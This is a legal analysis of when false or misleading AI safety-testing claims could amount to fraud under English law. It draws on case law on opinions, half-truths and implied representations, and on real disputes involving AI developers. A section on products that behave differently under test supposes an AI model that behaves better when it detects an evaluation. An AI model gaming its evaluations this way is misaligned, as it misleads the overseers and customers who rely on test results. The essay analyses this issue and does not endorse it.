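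The legal scholar Jeremy Horder points out that fraud causes harm through communication, so the threat of punishment can deter people from speaking and may unduly restrict their freedom of expression. He is writing about false political speech, where that danger is particularly serious. A company describing its own product to paying customers has a weaker claim to protection, though the public also has an interest in hearing what the company's tests found.

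The obvious reply is that the Act catches only dishonest statements, and candour does reduce the legal risk. The developer in the invented case would have had little to fear if it had reported the twelfth result. Anthropic, for example, published the high virology scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its experts' disagreement. Cutting such details while keeping a reassuring conclusion would make a document more misleading and increase the developer's legal risk. A well-advised developer would first cut broad assurances such as "safe to deploy", and readers would lose very little if the scores stayed.

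However, honest people may fear an investigation even if they expect to be acquitted. Fraud inquiries are slow. More than nine years after the Grenfell Tower fire, the CPS has not announced whether it will charge anyone. A developer might also be unsure how a jury would view its decision to leave out a test that its scientists thought was badly designed. The argument is strongest for judgements like this and weak for plain facts, such as which checkpoint the developer tested, because an honest company can check them.

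Nobody appears to have been charged under the Act over an AI safety claim, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would react. Companies that make claims about AI to investors already face legal risks, and these do not seem to have stopped them from talking about it. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two firms for false claims about predictive AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI-washing* says the firm's lawyers later looked at annual reports from three very different sectors and found well over a dozen references to AI in each, and more than 100 in one. It also cites a 2024 survey in which the number of Fortune 500 companies listing AI as a material business risk had risen by more than 400 per cent in a year. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies have commercial reasons to talk about AI that do not apply to publishing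 a failed test.

### The alternatives to a fraud charge

The narrow view depends on other laws being able to deal with misleading safety claims. A business customer's main options are civil claims for deceit and misrepresentation. Misrepresentation is easier to establish than deceit if a company's false statement led the customer to sign a contract with that company. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the customer can recover damages unless the company proves that it reasonably believed what it said. A developer with a failed test on file would struggle to prove that. The customer may also be able to rescind (undo) the contract.

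Both claims depend on reliance, which can be hard to prove. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) describes how Denmark's tax authority lost a claim for about £1.4 billion in an English court. Its largely automated system had paid 4,170 applications for tax refunds, checking that each form was complete but not meaningfully checking whether its contents were true. The court called the controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and found that they, rather than any misrepresentation, had caused the payments. English law accepts that a computer system can rely on a statement, but the authority could not show that anyone had designed its system on the assumption that applicants were telling the truth. The Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027. A bank whose procurement software checks only that a supplier has filled in the safety section could face the same difficulty.

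Ordinary consumers have stronger protection under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. These include presenting true information in a misleading way and omitting information that the average consumer needs. The practice must be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, but nobody needs to have been misled. Prosecutors do not have to prove knowledge or dishonesty for the offences of misleading action and misleading omission, though a trader that took proper precautions may have a defence. A further offence, falling short of professional diligence, does require knowledge or recklessness, but the Act treats a trader as reckless if it never considered whether its practice met that standard.

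The consumer rules also cover a trader that claims to follow a code of conduct but breaks one of the code's firm, verifiable requirements. Regulators can act on such a breach, but it is not a criminal offence. This rule might be useful against a developer that misreported its compliance with an industry code on safety testing. It is doubtful whether a developer's own safety framework would count as a code.

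All these rules protect only individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their business, such as someone who pays for a chatbot at home, and so exclude a bank or a hospital trust. Local trading standards services must enforce them, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now fine companies without going to court. The law firm Browne Jacobson (2025) puts the maximum fine at 10 per cent of global turnover for a company and £300,000 for an individual.

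The CMA has used these powers sparingly so far. Its *Direct consumer enforcement one year on* (2026) reports investigations into 14 businesses and fines totalling £4.7 million. Most of that money came from one case. White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences* reports that the CMA fined the company behind the AA and BSM driving schools £4.2 million over the way it added fees during online booking. The first wave of cases focused heavily on pricing, according to Travers Smith's *B2C businesses 5 key lessons from the CMA's recent consumer enforcement activity*, so AI safety claims would have to compete for the CMA's attention.

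The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's own regulator, can act on much less evidence. Its code requires advertisers to be able to substantiate objective claims, so a developer that advertised its model as "proven safe" would have to produce the proof. The ASA's *AI as a Marketing Term Report* advises advertisers not to imply capabilities that do not exist. *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, also from the ASA, mentions an upheld complaint that related closely to safety, about an advertisement for an AI product that made unauthorised medical claims and discouraged essential treatment. The ASA cannot impose fines and relies mainly on publicity, but Hogan Lovells notes that an adverse ruling creates a public record that may feed into later claims.

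A separate offence under the Financial Services Act 2012 protects investors. It is a crime to make a materially misleading statement, knowingly or recklessly, if the person making it intends to induce someone to make an investment decision or is reckless about whether it will. If a developer misled investors about its tests to sell them shares, this offence may fit better than fraud, because recklessness about the truth is enough and the prosecution need not separately prove dishonesty.

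Investors can also bring civil claims under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. If a prospectus was misleading, they do not have to prove that they relied on any particular statement in it. For annual reports and other published information, they must prove reliance and that a director or other senior manager knew of the problem, was reckless about it or dishonestly concealed it.

| Route | Who may act | Mental element | Is reliance needed? | Sanction |
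|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation, for comparison | Mainly the CPS and the Serious Fraud Office | Knowledge that the statement is or might be misleading, dishonesty, and intent to gain or cause loss | No | Up to ten years' imprisonment, a fine, or both |
| Deceit | A person who relied on the statement and lost by it | Knowledge or recklessness | Yes | Damages; the claimant may also be able to rescind the contract |
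| Misrepresentation | The other party to the contract | None for the claimant to prove, but the defendant can avoid damages by proving a reasonable belief | Yes | Damages, rescission, or both |
| Consumer rules of 2024 | Trading standards, the CMA and, in Northern Ireland, the Department for the Economy | None for misleading actions and omissions | No, but the practice must be likely to affect the average consumer's decision | CMA fines of up to 10% of global turnover; up to two years' imprisonment on conviction |
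| Advertising code | The ASA, usually after a complaint | None | No | A published ruling and an instruction to change or withdraw the advertisement |
| Misleading statements about investments | Mainly the Financial Conduct Authority | Knowledge or recklessness, or dishonest concealment, plus intent or recklessness about inducing an investment decision | No | Up to ten years' imprisonment, a fine, or both |

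Some statements fall outside every alternative in the table. A remark such as "we take safety seriously" is too vague to test, and it is unlikely to be fraud unless the speaker did not believe it. A false statement to a government tester about which version of a model it is examining is normally neither an advertisement nor part of a sale, and investors may never hear of it. Abroad, AI disclosure laws may cover some statements of this kind. A misleading research paper or conference talk that promotes no product is in much the same position. The Fraud Act could apply in these cases only if the speaker was dishonestly trying to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose it.

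The narrow view is hardest to defend when a seller lies privately to a business that does not rely on the lie. The bank that filed its safety answers unread would have no claim in deceit or misrepresentation. It is not a consumer or an investor, and an answer to a questionnaire is not an advertisement. Unless the answer became a term of the contract, fraud may be the only charge or claim available. One reason to accept that result comes from the Law Commission, which argued in its 1999 paper that conduct should not be a crime of dishonesty if it gave rise to no civil remedy. But Parliament did not write that limit into the Act, and a seller who lies to win £40 million is just as dishonest if the customer never reads the answer.

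## What a statement about safety testing represents

In the £40 million case, the developer told its customer, "we tested this model thoroughly before release and found it safe to deploy". It didn't say how many tests it had run, name a version or claim a particular result. To argue that the statement was false, a prosecutor would first have to say what the developer had represented, and the defence would probably contest this as strongly as dishonesty.

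A statement about safety testing can be false in several ways. The developer might expressly misstate a fact ("we ran twelve tests"), give an opinion it does not hold ("the model is safe"), tell a half-truth, or imply something false by its conduct, for instance by publishing a system card. One sentence can be false in more than one of these ways, but the prosecution has to prove different things for each.

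### Express facts

"We ran twelve tests" is usually easy to check against the developer's logs, but somebody still has to decide what the words mean. Suppose a bank's questionnaire asks, "Have you tested the model for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and did it pass?", with boxes for yes and no. The developer tested for all three and the model failed one, but the salesperson ticks yes.

A similar issue arose in *R v Adams*, a criminal case from the early 1990s about a car hire form. One question on the form covered motoring convictions in the past five years, any past disqualification from driving, and any pending prosecution or police enquiry. Adams ticked "No", which was true of the convictions but not of disqualification. He said he had answered the question as a whole truthfully. The trial judge ruled that the meaning of the form was a matter of law and that Adams should have ticked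 "Yes" if any part applied to him. The Court of Appeal agreed with this reading but said the judge should not have imposed it. It was for the jury to decide whether Adams had made a representation and whether it was false.

Lord Leggatt (2025) explained in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* that the hire form had legal effect, so a judge would have had to decide what the question meant if the insurer had wanted to cancel the policy. In a prosecution for fraud, however, what mattered was how Adams understood the question and how he believed the company would understand his answer.

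A court could interpret a developer's answer to a bank's question about safety testing differently in a contract case and a fraud trial. If the answer became a term of the contract and the bank sued for breach, a judge would give it a single correct meaning. In a fraud trial, a jury would ask what the developer's staff thought they were telling the bank. A salesperson who honestly misread the question would have a defence, but one who noticed the ambiguity and used it would not, because section 2 covers a person who knows that a statement might be misleading.

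### Opinions and the interest-rate traders

Whether a system is "safe to deploy" is largely a matter of opinion, so nobody can check it against a log in the same way. The leading decision on when an opinion is false is now *Hayes and Palombo*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2025.

The case concerned LIBOR, once the most widely used benchmark interest rate in the world. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The panels for the main currencies had sixteen banks, and LIBOR was the average of the middle eight rates. Contracts worth more than $300 trillion depended on it, so a trader with a large enough position could profit from a movement of a hundredth of a percentage point.

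Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo, first for UBS and then for Citigroup. Between 2006 and 2010 he asked the people who submitted his bank's rates to make them high or low to suit his trades, and made similar requests to brokers and to traders at other banks. Carlo Palombo worked at Barclays in London, trading contracts linked to EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged both men with conspiracy to defraud, a common-law offence that Parliament kept when it passed the Fraud Act. Juries convicted Hayes in 2015 and Palombo in 2019. Hayes received fourteen years in prison, later cut to eleven, and Palombo received four.

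Hayes admitted making the requests. His defence was that there was seldom a single correct rate to submit. A bank had usually not borrowed at the relevant moment, so its submitter was estimating what it would have paid. In Lord Leggatt's example, a submitter might honestly be able to say only that the rate lay between 2.50 and 2.53 per cent. Hayes said he had wanted submitters to choose whichever figure in such a range suited him, and he denied asking for figures they did not believe.

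The trial judge in effect withdrew that defence from the jury by directing them that, as a matter of law, a rate was not a genuine or honest assessment if the submitter had taken any account of trading advantage, even if he would have submitted the same figure anyway. Because Hayes admitted seeking favourable rates, the only question left for the jury was whether he had been dishonest. The directions at Palombo's trial were less open to criticism but contained the same basic error. The Court of Appeal repeatedly rejected the argument that such directions were wrong over ten years, but the Supreme Court unanimously accepted it and quashed both men's convictions.

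Lord Leggatt reasoned that a person who submits a rate represents that it is their opinion of the borrowing rate. The representation is true if they hold that opinion, however convenient the figure, and knowingly false if they do not. Whether they held it is a question of fact for the jury, which a judge cannot decide for them by interpreting the definition of LIBOR.

A statement of opinion can still lead to a criminal conviction. Lord Leggatt said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man. He also declined to follow an American appeal court, which in 2022 had cleared two men accused of rigging Deutsche Bank's submissions. That court held that a submission was not false if the bank could have borrowed at the rate given, whatever its motive. Lord Leggatt pointed out that on that test nobody could prove an inflated rate false, since a bank can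 always choose to borrow at more than the market rate. Hayes's lawyers accepted that the American approach was not English law.

The difference would matter if the defence called a scientist to say that she too would have released the model despite the failed test. On the American approach, her evidence might end the case. In England it would not, because the jury would have to decide whether the developer's own people thought the model was safe. Her evidence would still help the jury, since it is easier to believe that someone held a reasonable opinion. A developer that sincerely but foolishly believed the model was safe would have told the truth about its opinion, so the prosecution would need to find something else in the statement that was false.

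The prosecution might argue that the developer implied it had good grounds for its opinion. In *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation* (1884), a civil case, the seller of a hotel described its tenant as "most desirable" when the tenant had been paying his rent late and under pressure. The Court of Appeal held that this was more than an opinion. Because the seller knew the facts and the buyer did not, the seller had implied that he knew of facts that justified the description. A developer knows far more about its tests than a bank does, and "tested ... and found it safe" ties the opinion to the tests. The statement therefore probably implies that the results gave the developer reasonable grounds for its conclusion. A criminal court would also need proof that the developer knew the results did not, or might not, give it those grounds.

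### Motives and bare numbers

The SFO's indictment against Hayes alleged that the rates were false because he intended them to help his trading. Lord Leggatt thought this confused a motive for lying with a lie. Proof that Hayes wanted a trading advantage showed that he had a motive for getting submitters to misstate their opinions. A jury could infer from this motive that he intended them to do so, but the motive itself did not prove it.

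An AI developer's emails will probably contain plenty of evidence of commercial motives. Suppose the sales director told the safety team that a bank would drop the deal unless it had a clean report by Friday. A jury might conclude that the team signed a report it did not believe, or that the team already thought the model safe and would have written the same report without a deadline. The email would be stronger evidence if the developer had made a claim about its motives, such as "our safety team takes no account of commercial pressure", because the pressure would then bear directly on whether that claim was true.

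Lord Leggatt also observed that an interest rate is simply a number, which can be false or misleading only if someone represents it to be something that it is not. He criticised the SFO for failing to specify what a bank represented when it submitted a rate, why that representation arose and what made it false. A prosecutor would have to specify the same things for a refusal rate of 99 per cent. That figure can be true of single attempts even if an attacker who makes a hundred attempts usually succeeds at least once. It becomes misleading if the developer presents it as a measure of how the model would fare against a persistent attacker.

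*Hayes and Palombo* concerned conspiracy to defraud, but its reasoning probably also applies to the Fraud Act, because the Act covers representations about a state of mind. Lord Leggatt cited section 2 for the duty the prosecution relied on, which was everyone's duty not to make dishonest false representations for gain.

### Half-truths

The classic English prosecution for a half-truth is *R v Kylsant* (1932). Lord Kylsant chaired the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, a large shipping line. In 1928 it issued a prospectus inviting the public to lend it money. The prospectus stated, accurately, that the company's average annual balance over the previous ten years would have covered the interest on the new loan more than five times. It did not make clear that the company owed that average to the boom around the end of the First World War and had traded at a loss since 1921. A jury convicted Lord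 Kylsant, who went to prison for twelve months, and the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction. It held that a document could be false because of the overall impression it gave, even if each statement in it was true.

Kylsant's prosecutors had to show that his prospectus fell under a Victorian statute that punished statements "false in any material particular". The argument is easier under the Fraud Act, which also covers "misleading" statements. An AI developer could repeat Kylsant's method almost exactly by publishing a model's average safety score across all its checkpoints when the early checkpoints did well and the last one did badly.

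The invented case is similar. All eleven passes in the system card are real, but a reader would naturally assume they describe the product on sale.

Every summary of safety testing leaves something out, and even a 200-page system card leaves out a great deal. One way to judge an omission is to add the missing fact to the original claim and see how the claim changes. Suppose a developer tells a bank that its model passed eleven evaluations. That would do little to reassure the bank if the developer added that all eleven were run on an earlier version, and that the version being sold failed the only evaluation it was given. Adding that the evaluators finished a week late would not weaken the claim. A harder case is a test that the developer dropped because its scientists found a bug in the scoring. Leaving that out might mislead nobody if the bug was real and serious, but a bank might reasonably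 want to know about it if the scientists found the bug only after seeing the result.

The CPS's *Fraud Act 2006* gives the example of an applicant who omits previous convictions from an application form. This omission is a half-truth, because an applicant who lists no convictions on a form that asks for them implies that there are none. A developer that listed no failed evaluations on a questionnaire that asked for them would likewise imply that there were none. If the customer has not asked and the developer says nothing, whether the developer had a legal duty to speak is a separate question.

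A statement can also be true when someone makes it and become misleading later. According to the CPS, a person may commit the offence by failing to correct a false impression after circumstances change, provided the original representation can be regarded as continuing. The idea comes from cases such as *DPP v Ray*, which the House of Lords decided in the 1970s. Ray and his friends ordered a restaurant meal, meaning to pay. After the main course they changed their minds, waited until the waiter had left the room and ran. The House of Lords upheld Ray's conviction by three to two. The majority reasoned that by ordering, and then sitting there like any other customer, he had gone on representing that he intended to pay.

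Suppose the developer truthfully told the bank in March that the model had passed every evaluation so far. The model failed the twelfth evaluation in April, and the two sides signed in May. If the developer carried on negotiating without disclosing the failure, a prosecutor could argue that it was still making the March statement. The argument would be weaker for a dated system card with a change log, because readers can see that it describes the position on a particular day. And since the judges in *Ray* were divided, a court might hesitate to treat every old safety claim on a website as a continuing representation.

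### What a developer implies by its conduct

A person can make a representation without any relevant words, as the schoolboy with the obsolete Yugoslav banknotes did. A system card contains written statements, but publishing it is also conduct of this kind. Publication presumably implies that the developer ran the tests the card describes and did not make up the results. It is harder to decide what else publication implies, and most of the guidance comes from civil claims, many of them against banks.

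In *Geest v Fyffes* (1999), Mr Justice Colman suggested a test, which the Court of Appeal approved in 2018. The court asks whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would naturally assume that the true state of affairs did not exist, and that they would necessarily have heard about it if it did. In the invented case, a reasonable bank would surely assume that the version on sale had not failed its only safety evaluation, and that the developer would have mentioned a failure before claiming to have found the model safe.

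The Court of Appeal added that the implication must be drawn from clear words or clear conduct, because the test would otherwise leave little of *caveat emptor*. A seller would be making a representation whenever it kept quiet about something a buyer would expect to hear.

The High Court's *Loreley 30 v Credit Suisse* (2023) shows how demanding this can be. According to Enyo Law's *High court reiterates need to prove reliance on implied misrepresentations*, an investment vehicle set up by the German bank IKB paid Credit Suisse $100 million in 2007 for notes linked to a portfolio of 100 mortgage-backed securities. The vehicle later claimed that Credit Suisse had made various implied representations, some of them about honesty. Mrs Justice Cockerill rejected the claim mainly because it came too late, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Representations, reverse engineering, and Russian dolls* explains,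 but she also found that Credit Suisse had not made the representations.

She refused to find a representation on the *Geest* test alone. She also noted that courts are less willing to imply a representation if its meaning is vague or "elastic", and that earlier cases did not support a general implied promise of honesty in business dealings. The context mattered a good deal, because IKB was a highly sophisticated bank whose vehicles had bought more than 160 similar products, and the documents told buyers to make their own assessment and disclaimed responsibility for omissions. IKB's side argued that the securities were a "black box" to outside investors, but the Credit Suisse team selling the notes had no better access to the underlying information than IKB did.

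As in *Loreley*, an AI developer's customer may be a large bank with its own experts, and the developer's terms may be full of disclaimers. The invented case differs in that the developer made a specific claim about its tests, and the bank could not see the twelfth result, which was in the developer's own files. A disclaimer might not help the developer much, because a warning that no evaluation can prove a model safe covers the risk of undiscovered failures but does not disclose a failure the developer has already found.

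If the developer had reported the twelfth result on page 150 of the system card and sent the card to the bank, the context would favour the developer far more. Loreley and the cases behind it require a court to read a statement together with the other documents that passed between the parties. A sophisticated buyer might be expected to have read that far. A developer that buried the result there hoping nobody would find it could still risk conviction, though the prosecution would have to explain how a statement could mislead someone who had received the correction.

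Courts have been more willing to imply a representation that is simple and central to the deal. In the 2018 case about the *Geest* test, the Court of Appeal held that by offering a customer a contract linked to LIBOR, RBS had represented that it was not itself manipulating LIBOR. By the same reasoning, a developer that relies on a benchmark score when offering a model represents that it has not rigged the benchmark. It would be much harder to infer from the same conduct a representation that the benchmark was the best available, or that another laboratory would have reached the same conclusion.

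### Hiding a result and keeping quiet about it

The most recent major decision on implied representations is the Privy Council's *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd (Appellant) v Bidzina Ivanishvili and 6 others* (2025). Ivanishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia, put about $750 million into two life insurance policies on Credit Suisse's advice. His relationship manager there dealt fraudulently with the money. The Bermudian courts found that by recommending the policies, the manager had implied that neither he nor the bank intended to manage the assets fraudulently. Ivanishvili had never consciously thought about whether anyone was telling him this.

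The Privy Council held that a person can be deceived by an implied statement without consciously thinking about it. For example, a cab driver who stops for a passenger assumes that she will pay. If she never meant to, she has deceived him, even though he gave it no thought. The deceit claim still failed because the claimants had brought it too late under Georgian law. The ruling does not bind the English courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *Ignorance is bliss* expects it to be very persuasive.

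The part about conscious awareness matters little for a fraud charge, since the Act does not require anyone to be deceived. The Privy Council's account of what counts as a representation is more useful. It includes any words or act calculated to make another person believe something, even an act that person never sees. In one case it discussed, the seller of a flat covered up dry rot before the buyer came to look, and by doing so represented that there was none. A seller who knows of a hidden defect but does nothing to conceal it has merely kept quiet, and normally is not liable.

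A developer that never told the bank about the twelfth evaluation might argue that it was like the second seller. That argument would be weaker if its staff had deleted the failed row from the results table and renumbered the rest, or had changed the heading from "All evaluations" to "Selected evaluations" in the draft but sent the bank a copy with the old heading. Those would be acts of concealment, and the edit history would probably show who made each change.

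### How far the civil tests carry into criminal law

Criminal courts do not have to follow these civil cases, but criminal and civil courts already draw on each other's decisions. The Privy Council relied on *DPP v Ray*, a criminal case, and thought its reasoning would apply equally to a civil claim for deceit. In *Hayes and Palombo*, Lord Leggatt cited a civil case to support his point that the speaker's own understanding is what counts.

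A criminal trial would differ most from *Geest* and *Loreley* on that last point. A civil court decides whether there was an implied representation by asking what a reasonable recipient would have understood. A jury could start there, because the natural meaning of a sentence is good evidence of what its author expected people to understand, but it would also have to consider the author's actual state of mind. If the developer's staff meant something narrower that was true, and never thought that the bank might read more into it, they did not know that the sentence might be misleading. If someone had written "they'll think this means the final version" in the margin of the draft, it would be very hard to claim that nobody had thought of it.

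Judges in civil cases insist on clear words or conduct because they do not want to upset commercial deals over things nobody said. The defence could fairly argue that a criminal court should be at least as cautious, because it would be odd to imprison someone for a statement too unclear to support a claim for damages. A prosecutor would reply that Parliament chose the word "misleading" to catch people who avoid clear words. The jury would weigh both arguments, although a judge can stop a case if no jury could properly read the statement as the prosecution does.

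### Products that behave differently under test

A model might also pass its evaluations because it behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. The nearest English cases are about diesel cars. Mr Justice Waksman (2021), in *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors*, dealt with claims by about 86,000 owners of Volkswagen group cars. Software in the engines could detect an official emissions test and switch to a mode that kept nitrogen oxides below the legal limit. On the road, the engines ran in another mode, and their emissions exceeded the limit. In 2020 the same judge had held that the software was a "defeat device".

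The owners said that by putting the cars on the market, the manufacturers had implied that they had carried out all the required testing properly and honestly, and that the cars contained nothing to prevent accurate testing. The manufacturers asked the judge to throw out the deceit claim because the owners could not show that they had consciously thought about any such representations. He refused, partly because he considered these representations simpler than those in the banking cases. But for that hearing he had to assume that the manufacturers had made the representations. Volkswagen settled the claims in 2022 without admitting liability, so no trial decided whether they had.

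A much larger case went to judgment on 10 July 2026. The High Court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), describes claims by around 1.6 million people against manufacturers including Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën and Renault-Nissan. The claimants argued that various settings in the cars' emissions controls were unlawful because the controls worked less well on the road than in the test. The judge, who had also decided *Loreley*, ruled that a defeat device had to sense the test and operate with the purpose of making the controls work better during it, so a difference in performance was not enough.

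Most of the claimants' allegations failed. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed every allegation of an unlawful device against Ford, Renault and Nissan, and upheld one each against Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën. The law firm Leigh Day (2026) counted three of the twenty sample vehicles as having prohibited devices. Both sides were considering appeals in July. The trial concerned emissions rules, not deceit, so it did not decide what the manufacturers had represented to buyers.

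The judgment is still a reason not to assume that test results are false because they differ from results in ordinary use. All the parties accepted that the cars did not have to meet the test limits outside the test. Similarly, "the model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests in our evaluation" may represent only what happened in that evaluation. To show that the statement was misleading, a prosecutor would need evidence that the developer had presented the figure as a guide to ordinary use, or had hidden something that made the test unrepresentative.

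The comparison is imperfect because engineers write the software that makes a car respond to a test, whereas a language model might pick up signs that it is being tested and behave better without anyone having intended it. That lack of purpose could have decided the emissions case, but it would matter less under the Fraud Act, because the charge would be about what the developer told people. If the developer knew that its model behaved better whenever it detected a test, and still quoted the scores to a bank as a guide to everyday performance, the statement could be misleading even though nobody had built anything like a defeat device.

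The diesel trial also suggests that a prosecutor should avoid having to disprove a claim about how often an AI model does harm in ordinary use. After hearing months of evidence, the judge found that none of the methods for isolating the effect of a particular setting on emissions was entirely satisfactory, and proving a model's rate of harm could be at least as difficult. It should be easier to prove which version of the model the developer tested.

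### Reading the developer's sentence

The developer's sentence to the bank contains or implies several representations, and some are much easier to prove false than others.

| What the bank might take from the sentence | Where it comes from | What had happened | How strong the point is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer did a lot of testing | "tested ... thoroughly" | It ran twelve evaluations | Weak: this is largely true, and "thoroughly" is mostly opinion |
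| The tests were on the version for sale, or on one the developer thought equivalent | "this model" | Eleven of the twelve were on an earlier checkpoint | Strong, unless the developer really thought the two versions equivalent |
| The developer disclosed every test it ran | Nothing clear in the sentence | It left one out of the system card | Weak, unless the card or a questionnaire answer claimed to be complete |
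| The model passed every test | "found it safe" | It failed one | Moderate: a developer can honestly find a model safe despite a failure |
| The developer knew of no result that seriously undermined its conclusion | "tested ... and found it safe" | It knew that the release version had failed | Strong, unless it really believed that the twelfth test was faulty |
| The developer believed that the model was safe enough to release | "safe to deploy" | Only its staff's evidence and records can show this | Depends entirely on what they thought |

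The defence would probably argue, with some justification, that the word "safe" is too vague to be false. It could mean that the model will not help anyone make a weapon, that it will not give customers bad advice, or only that it met the developer's own conditions for release. No model is safe in every sense, and a bank's engineers would know that. If the developer had said only "our model is safe", a jury might well treat it as the kind of thing every supplier says.

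But the warning in *Loreley* about vague meanings concerns representations that a court is asked to imply. The developer used the word "safe" expressly, so the jury would have to decide what the developer meant by it. In a civil claim for deceit over an ambiguous statement, the claimant must show that they understood it in the sense that was false. In *Smith v Chadwick* (1884), which the Privy Council discussed, an investor lost because he had never told the court how he had read an ambiguous line in a prospectus. Under the Act, a prosecutor does not have to prove how the bank read the sentence, but must still identify a meaning that was false or misleading and show that the developer knew the bank might take it that way.

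The surrounding documents might define "safe". If the developer's safety framework ruled out deploying a model that failed the twelfth evaluation, "safe to deploy" would have a fairly exact meaning, at least for the staff who had to apply the framework. Without such a document, the word would still convey that the developer thought the model was safe in some reasonable sense. A release manager who had written to a colleague, "there is no way this is safe", could not defend the claim by pointing to its vagueness, because they did not believe it in any sense.

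Vagueness is a better defence for a manager who had a particular meaning in mind, believed that the model met it, and did not realise that the bank might understand something else. Even that manager would have to explain the statement "we tested this model", which is not vague. A careful prosecutor would therefore base the charge on the model version and the omitted result. The prosecutor might allege that the developer falsely represented that it knew of no failed safety evaluation of the model it was selling. The jury could then decide the case without agreeing on what makes an AI model safe.

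## Disputed safety statements by AI developers

Critics of real AI developers have rarely had evidence as definite as the prosecutor has in the invented case, where the version for sale failed a test. Since 2024 they have complained about an advertised error rate, a late safety report, safeguards that a company allegedly left out and a test environment that failed to contain its models. Most of these critics are campaigners or American state officials. None of the disputes below is in itself evidence of fraud, because a company can make a wrong statement or break a promise without anyone acting dishonestly or intending to gain by it.

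### A published error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the company claimed on its website that its rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations (false or misleading model outputs) were below 0.001 per cent, or 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

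The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the software was less accurate than Pieces claimed and that the figures may have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces settled in September 2024 by giving the state a formal undertaking. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, 2024), but the settlement included none. Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

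This was an express statement of fact that somebody could in principle check, though doing so would be laborious. If errors occur independently, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 outputs without finding a critical error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000, since (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Pieces had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for a sample of this size.

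The reviewers would also need to know the rate's denominator. One critical error per 100,000 summaries would mean 54 errors in 5.4 million summaries, while one per 100,000 sentences would mean 1,080 if each summary had twenty sentences. A hospital could easily assume the first when a company meant the second. An English prosecutor would therefore have to prove how the company calculated the figure, what its staff thought hospitals would take it to mean, and that they knew it might mislead. The Texas settlement did not decide any of these points.

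### Google's promise to explain who tested its models

Promises are harder to call false than numerical claims. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and fifteen other organisations signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that the signatories undertook to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, and to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part in assessing those risks.

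Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. But by then Google had offered the model to all its free users, TIME reported. Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. A fuller version followed on 28 April, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

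In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The published list now has 63 names. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by the campaign group PauseAI, calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories complained that Google had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had taken part in the testing.

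Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of its development process. It also told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 to AISI only after the March release, and named three of its other outside testers, including Apollo Research.

Whether Google broke its promise depends on how one reads the commitments. They set a deadline for publishing a safety framework, but none for reporting safety tests of a particular model. They do not define "deploying", and the promise of public transparency has an exception for commercially sensitive information whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm. Companies must consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", but they did not promise that a government would test every model before its release. PauseAI argued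 in its background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that the late report broke only the spirit of the promise to assess risks, but that Google had explicitly broken the promise to explain the role of governments. Google's answer in August, five months after the release, partly fulfilled that second promise.

Even a clear breach would not make the original promise a false representation. A promise conveys that the person making it intends to keep it, so the prosecution would have to prove that in May 2024 Google did not intend to keep its promise, which the parliamentarians did not allege. The commitments were also voluntary, so there was no regulator to rule on the complaint.

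Google's August reply is a different kind of statement because it describes testing that had already happened. Although accurate, it can leave a very different impression without the date of that testing. A reader told only that AISI checks models "as part of our development process" might assume that it had checked this one before the public could use it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported the statement without the timing, while TIME reported both. Google could fairly say that a model it still called experimental was in development, and because it gave TIME the timing, there is little reason to think it was trying to hide when the testing took place.

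Other companies have disagreed with their critics over the scope of such promises. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

### OpenAI's framework and its safeguards

Developers' safety frameworks contain more precise promises than the Seoul commitments, and a California law, SB 53, has made some of those promises binding. The law took effect in January 2026, and the first prominent complaint under it came within weeks.

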